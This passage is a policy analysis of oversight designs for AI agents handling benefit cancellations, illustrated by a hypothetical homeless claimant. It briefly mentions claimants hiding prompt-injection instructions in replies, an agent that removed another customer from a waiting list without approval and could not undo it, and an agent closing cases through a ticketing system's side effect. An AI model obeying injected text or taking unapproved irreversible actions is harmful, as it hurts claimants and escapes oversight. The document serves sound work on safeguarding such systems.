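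They think governments can stop most surges, but the quickest method is to make applying harder, for instance by charging a fee. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because of a wave of AI-written ones. A fee to appeal against a benefit decision would deter someone who has just lost a week's income far more than it would a company, whether or not she had used an agent.

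## Oversight designs for agents in government services

An agency that uses an AI agent for payment cancellations must decide what the agent may do alone and who can correct it. Existing proposals amount to eight designs, most of which an agency can combine. The designs differ greatly in cost and in the mistakes they would catch. A hypothetical agency helps illustrate these differences.

### Leon's cancellation

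Suppose the law says that an agency *may* cancel the unemployment benefit of anyone who misses a third appointment without a reasonable excuse. People who lose the payment must wait four weeks and apply again. Every week 4,000 people miss a third appointment, and an AI agent handles their cases. It reads each file, messages the person and sends two reminders over 14 days. It then finds a reasonable excuse in 2,000 cases and recommends a warning in 500 and cancellation in 1,500. Australia cancelled payments at close to that rate under one rule before the government paused it.

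Leon is one of the 1,500. He lost his room three weeks ago, sleeps in his car and no longer has a phone, so none of the messages reached him. His file contains a letter the post office returned and a record that his rent assistance ended. It also has the phone number of a charity that once helped him apply, but the agent can message only claimants. The agent drafts a cancellation on the ground that he ignored three messages.

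For the costs below, we assume that an official needs half an hour to decide a case the agent has prepared, works 38 hours a week and costs $150,000 a year.

### What official guidance requires

Official guidance on agents is recent and mostly advisory. The strictest is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data. Cancelling Leon's payment is high-risk, and even reading his file is sensitive, so a government agency that followed this advice would not use the agent at all. But the six agencies are mainly worried about attackers, such as a person with few access rights who tricks an agent with many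 into approving payments. They do not discuss whether an agent would treat claimants fairly.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises departments to consider an agent only if they have defined the outcome, the limits of its decisions and who is accountable, and can test and monitor the risks. The guide favours narrow internal tasks, with public servants making the final decisions. It adds two principles for agents, "bounded autonomy" (tight limits on an agent's data, tools and actions) and "recoverability" (staff can pause the agent and return to a safe state).

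On 4 June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced Australia's main document, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. Agencies must make a person accountable for each agent's decisions, keep people overseeing the system and monitor it continuously. But the Digital Transformation Agency accepts a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and step in if needed. For irreversible or high-risk actions, it asks for a way to intervene but not for approval in advance. Leon's agency could therefore follow the addendum and still let the agent cancel his payment while someone only monitored it.

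Legislation would be a bigger obstacle. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission federal bills, says that software needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The provision must also identify, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. Agencies should seek legal advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a provision that lets software exercise discretion. Provisions authorising automated decisions in general are already common. The Department counted 46 in primary legislation, some with safeguards and some without.

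American states and cities can use the *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide from the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Its principles include human ownership and an accessible audit trail, but it has no official force.

### Who may decide to cancel

One design bars agents from discretionary decisions. The Human Technology Institute wants a law against using automation to make any discretionary part of a decision or to narrow an official's discretion, unless exceptional circumstances justify it on human rights grounds. The agent could still collect Leon's records and send him reminders, but an official would choose between a warning and cancellation.

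The cost depends on what counts as discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel groups discretion with other judgements, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts". On that broad view, the agent also can't decide whether an excuse is reasonable, so officials must decide all 4,000 cases. That takes 2,000 hours a week, or 53 staff at about $8 million a year. If the agent is barred only from choosing the penalty, officials decide the 2,000 cases without an excuse, which takes 26 staff and costs about $4 million a year.

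Barring software from exercising discretion does not prevent decisions based on wrong facts, such as those behind Robodebt's debts. Governments may also pass laws that override the bar. Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* describes a bill that would let software exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements in the National Disability Insurance Scheme.

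Caputo draws a related design from American administrative law. American courts expect Congress to be extremely explicit when it hands an agency a question of major importance, and Caputo suggests that people might similarly mark some decisions as ones that no AI may take. Where an AI system works out the technical details of a rule, an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it concerns governing advanced AI, so applying it to benefits decisions is an extrapolation.

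The comparison works well for the agent's instructions. A senior official should decide how long the agent waits for a reply and when a warning is enough, because those choices affect 78,000 proposed cancellations a year. The comparison is less useful for Leon, because the American doctrine covers large questions of policy, and his benefit isn't one, however much it matters to him. Caputo's point about public comment on new rules may help him more, because the people a rule affects know things that officials don't. If Leon's agency had published its draft instructions, a homelessness charity could have pointed out that people who lose their homes often lose their phones too.

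A cheaper design lets the agent decide in a person's favour but never refuse, reduce or cancel a payment. The agent closes the 2,500 cases where it finds an excuse or recommends a warning, and officials decide the other 1,500, including Leon's. This design needs 20 staff, 33 fewer than the broad bar, and costs $3 million a year.

Mistakes will offset some of that saving. Suppose the benefit is $400 a week, so that wrongly sparing someone a cancellation costs the government $1,600. Thirty-three salaries come to about $95,000 a week, so the design saves money only if the agent makes fewer than about 60 more of these mistakes a week than officials would have, or 2.4 per cent of the cases it closes. Some claimants would also try to trick the agent by hiding instructions in their replies, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that is not allowed to refuse claims can still leave one undecided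 for months, so every open case needs a date on which it passes to an official.

None of the official guidance adopts this asymmetry outright, but several proposals come close. Freeths' *The autonomous governance frontier*, a law firm's commentary on agents and data protection, recommends human review of every rejection in recruitment. The Human Technology Institute wants genuine human oversight of automated decisions that may harm someone's legal rights. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes a bill that would have let assessors overturn results that were too low. Aged Care Insite reports that the House of Representatives later rejected the bill.

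Canada's guide supports a third arrangement, in which the agent prepares each case and an official decides it. If this covers every case, it costs as much as the broad bar. Its weakness, as in Dana's case, is that the official sees only what the agent selects. An official in a hurry would approve Leon's draft, while one with half an hour might notice the returned letter and ring the charity. The Government of Canada warns that overworked staff may begin to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions, and it asks departments to plan for reviewer fatigue as they use agents more.

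The agency could make officials read the file and record a provisional view before they see the agent's recommendation. This would make them less tempted to defer to the agent, but it would take longer, and a manager under pressure to cut costs would probably drop it early.

### Overrides and automatic escalation

An override matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agency has cancelled Leon's payment and he walks into an office a week later. If the official at the desk can override the cancellation, she can restore the payment so that he has money that week, and record that he had no home or phone. Otherwise, she can only help him ask for a review.

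Staff can write down a reason for an override in a minute or two, and publishing the override rates takes little work. The reasons are more useful than the rates. If staff cite lost housing in 40 of a month's 60 overrides, the agency knows which of its instructions to change. The rates alone can do harm. One office may override 12 per cent of results and another 3 per cent because the first serves more homeless people, and a manager who sees only the percentages may tell the first office to behave like the second. Staff should also have to give a written reason when they agree with a result.

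This design has many supporters in Australia, mostly because of the aged care tool. The Ombudsman recommended a power to substitute decisions in aged care, and *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has called for legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require an override for high-risk decisions across the federal government. Chaney criticised the government's own change to aged care because it covered only results that were "clearly incorrect". Leon's cancellation would not meet that threshold, judging by the file. A news report on Kate Chaney's website (2026) says the government is unlikely to support her bill while it develops its own safeguards.

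The Human Technology Institute would allow officials to replace an automated decision with their own unless theirs would be less accurate or contrary to human rights. The aim is sensible, but the condition is awkward because somebody must judge which decision is more accurate before the official may act. The institute also wants agencies to record complaints and staff reports of errors and give the data to oversight bodies on request, which is a weaker requirement than publication.

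A case can be escalated before the payment stops, provided that software outside the agent applies the triggers. The software would send Leon's case to an official after a returned letter or the end of his rent assistance, treating either as a sign of hardship. It would also do so if the evidence conflicted, for example if a provider's note said he attended on the day the computer recorded him as absent.

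Uncertainty is harder to detect, because an agent's statement that it is confident may be unreliable. The agency can instead run the case several times and compare the recommendations. Suppose the agent recommends cancellation in 80 per cent of runs on Leon's file and a home visit in the rest. Five separate runs would all recommend cancellation only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), so a rule that escalates any disagreement would catch his case about two times in three. It would not catch a mistake that the agent makes on every run.

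If triggers catch 15 per cent of the 1,500 proposed cancellations and each takes two hours to investigate, the agency needs 12 staff, at $1.8 million a year. The main weakness of triggers is that they miss hardship that isn't recorded. For example, a woman whose partner reads her messages may have an ordinary file. Canada's guide describes agents that automatically escalate borderline files for full human review, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends escalation procedures at each decision point. As with the aged care tool, escalation is enough only if the official who receives Leon's case can keep his payment going.

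### Permissions and delayed effect

The agency can also limit what the agent is technically able to do. For example, it could let the agent read files and draft letters but withhold the credentials needed to change a payment. This is cheap and works even if the agent misreads its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident in August in which an agent carried out a customer's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

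A permission list is reliable only if somebody has checked how the older systems respond to each permitted action. In one of the Canadian guide's case studies, an agent was supposed only to draft replies, but the department's ticketing system automatically marked a case as closed after certain replies. The agent therefore closed cases during a busy period, and some clients received incomplete service. Australian job seekers lost payments in much the same way, because the payment system acted automatically once an officer recorded a failure. In Leon's agency, the agent must not be able to record "no reasonable excuse" if that entry triggers a cancellation.

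The agency could make some mistakes reversible by sending a notice and continuing to pay for 14 days before a cancellation takes effect. If the penalty is always four weeks without payment, this delay only postpones it, so it costs the government little. The delay costs more when someone has stopped replying because they have found a job, since the agency pays them $800 in benefits for that fortnight.

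But a delay protects only people who receive the notice, and Leon's would go to the same dead phone number. For him, the 14 days should start when somebody has reached him, with a limit of perhaps eight weeks so that nobody can keep a payment by avoiding the agency. If he still had a room and lost it, repaying him later would not get it back. The Government of Canada recommends human approval for actions that cannot be fully undone, and wants lawyers to identify uses where an agent is inappropriate for that reason.

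Leon's agency could combine these designs. The agent closes the 2,500 favourable cases and has no permission to cancel. Triggers send 225 of the remaining cases for a two-hour enquiry, and officials spend half an hour on each of the other 1,275. Altogether this takes about 1,090 hours a week, which requires 29 staff and costs a total of $4.3 million a year.

Under this design, the agent drafts a cancellation in Leon's case on day 14, and the case goes to an official because the letter to him was returned. On day 15 she rings the charity, which knows where he parks. On day 17 he comes in and explains what happened, and she records that he had a reasonable excuse, so his payment never stops. If the charity hadn't known where he was, she would have had to decide with little more information than the agent had, but she would at least have known that the messages had probably not reached him.

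### How many cases to audit

None of this measures how often wrong cancellations still get through. To find out, the agency needs to reinvestigate a random sample of finished cases, and it should decide in advance at what error rate it will stop the system.

Suppose 2 per cent of cancellations are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen case is correct is 0.98, so the chance that *n* cases are all correct is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, the agency needs

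1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

It must therefore audit 149 cases. At two hours each, that is 298 hours, or about a week's work for eight people. If the auditors recognise only 70 per cent of the errors, the apparent error rate will be 1.4 per cent and they will need to audit 213 cases.

A rule that stops the agent whenever an audit of 149 cases finds at least one error would also stop an agent with an error rate of 0.5 per cent in 53 per cent of audits, so one error does not show that the rate is 2 per cent. Managers would soon learn to ignore such a rule. A better rule is to audit 600 cases and stop the agent if seven or more are wrong. This has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an agent that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and only about a 3 per cent chance of stopping one that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. The larger audit takes 1,200 hours, and if it lasts a month,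 about 120 more people will wrongly lose their payments before it ends.

A low overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 75 of the week's 1,500 cancellations concern homeless people, and the agent is wrong about 30 of them and right about everyone else. Its overall error rate is 2 per cent, but its error rate for homeless people is 40 per cent. A random sample of 149 cancellations would include only about seven homeless people. The agency should therefore draw a separate sample from each group it has reason to worry about.

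Sampling suits large volumes of decisions. Australia's software unlawfully cancelled about 36 job seekers' payments a month, so an auditor would have needed four months to collect 149 cases. When volumes are that low, an agency should check every decision. In the Australian case, comparing one cancellation with the statute would have been enough to find the defect, because every cancellation had the same one.

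Auditors should count a false finding that Leon was absent as an error. If the decision-maker lawfully chose cancellation over a warning, auditors should not count that choice as an error and should check only whether the decision-maker considered his circumstances.

The Human Technology Institute wants agencies to be required to test their systems for errors before and after launch. Canada's guide recommends spot checks and having experts do the agent's work by hand for comparison. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires continuous monitoring. Both governments want agencies to be able to switch an agent off, but neither guide gives an error rate at which they must do so. That leaves the decision to managers, who may by then have promised savings that depend on the agent.

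### Oversight inside and outside the agency

Schmitz and colleagues looked at whether public bodies are organised to govern agents. They identified five tasks: dividing responsibility between units, seeing what agents are doing, and testing, securing and auditing them. Some of the review teams the German officials described could veto a project. These teams often had an adversarial relationship with the staff building a system, and some interviewees said they trimmed their projects before showing them to the reviewers.

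Schmitz and colleagues conclude that one-off approvals cannot keep up with agents, and that the departments using them must do much of the daily oversight, with some central control. At Leon's agency, for example, a review team might approve the agent in January and not be told when somebody halves the time for replies in March. But the officials they interviewed described ordinary staff as overloaded and short of digital skills, so caseworkers who must both supervise an agent and decide cases may do neither properly. The evidence is also thin. All six interviewees came from a course on AI in government that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

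The study recommends separate tools for technical teams and subject experts, because they look for different problems. It also recommends that caseworkers help design the screens they use to supervise an agent, and that a person take over when an old system hides part of a process from the monitoring software.

An agency that checks itself may still prefer not to find problems. An independent monitor would have access to the agent's instructions, model version and action log, and to a copy of the agent for running test cases. In Leon's agency, the monitor could list everyone whose letters came back before the agent recommended cancellation. It could also rerun Leon's file with a settled address to see whether the recommendation changed. The log has to be trustworthy, and the Canadian guide requires one that the agent cannot alter. The Digital Transformation Agency also suggests saving the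 reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This record is useful, but a monitor should test it by rerunning cases.

The Robodebt Royal Commission and Carney both wanted a monitoring body. The Human Technology Institute proposes supporting existing regulators to enforce the law and adding an AI Commissioner to advise them. A monitoring body needs expensive technical staff and access to very private files. Australia's Ombudsman already has much of the legal access this requires. The Ombudsman Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) lets it obtain documents, examine witnesses, enter premises and access records remotely.

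A monitor's access is of little use unless the monitor examines the system itself. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported in April that the Ombudsman was looking into complaints about an aged care tool but not directly investigating its algorithm, a distinction critics called almost absurd. The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's results for the final report either, and can only recommend changes. The government's planned AI Review Committee, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) described as advising on high-risk uses, would be an even weaker check because it advises from inside the government.

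### Which designs would have caught the earlier failures

Everything in the table below is inferred, because nobody tried these designs on the four schemes. It is also easy to choose the right safeguard once an inquiry has found the fault. The inferences also depend on the agencies obeying the safeguards, which is doubtful for Robodebt, where senior officials already had legal advice against income averaging.

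The Digital Transformation Agency also now forbids agencies to take an agent beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that the quality of their data suits the agent's level of autonomy. This rule might have stopped Robodebt earlier than any of the eight designs, because an employer's total for a year would have failed the test as evidence of what someone earned in a fortnight.

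| Failure | Designs that would probably have caught it (inference) | Designs that would probably have missed it (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | **Escalation for conflicting evidence:** a full year's employment beside months on benefit would have sent many cases to staff. **Random audits:** auditors who obtained payslips would have found false debts in the first sample. **An independent monitor:** it could have read the legal advice, if it was willing to ask. | **A bar on automating discretion:** the fault lay in the facts and the law, not in a choice of outcome. **An official's decision:** staff in the manual version raised the same kind of debt. |
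| Job seekers' cancellations | **Limited permissions:** if only an officer could cancel a payment, recording a failure would not have done so automatically. **An override:** officers had spoken to each person and could have spared many of them. **Audits against the statute:** one case would have revealed the missing choice. | **Escalation:** a senior officer using the same software would have had no choice either. **A bar on automating discretion:** it would have failed unless somebody noticed that "must" had become "may". |
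| Dutch childcare benefits | **An independent monitor:** it could have found the use of nationality in the risk model and told parliament what small errors were costing families. **Audits of whom the model selected:** these could have shown the excess of foreign and poorer families. | **An official's decision or an override:** officials already decided, and the court held that they could not reclaim less. **An error rate for stopping:** auditors would have counted a harsh demand as correct under the law at the time. |
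| Aged care tool | **An override:** an assessor could have raised the first patient with motor neurone disease whose priority was too low. **Audits by independent clinicians:** these would have compared results with people's needs. **An independent monitor:** with the full rules, it could have looked for conditions that the algorithm underrated. | **An official's sign-off:** delegates had to accept the algorithm's level. **Escalation without power to change the result:** the algorithm would have returned the same level from the same answers. |
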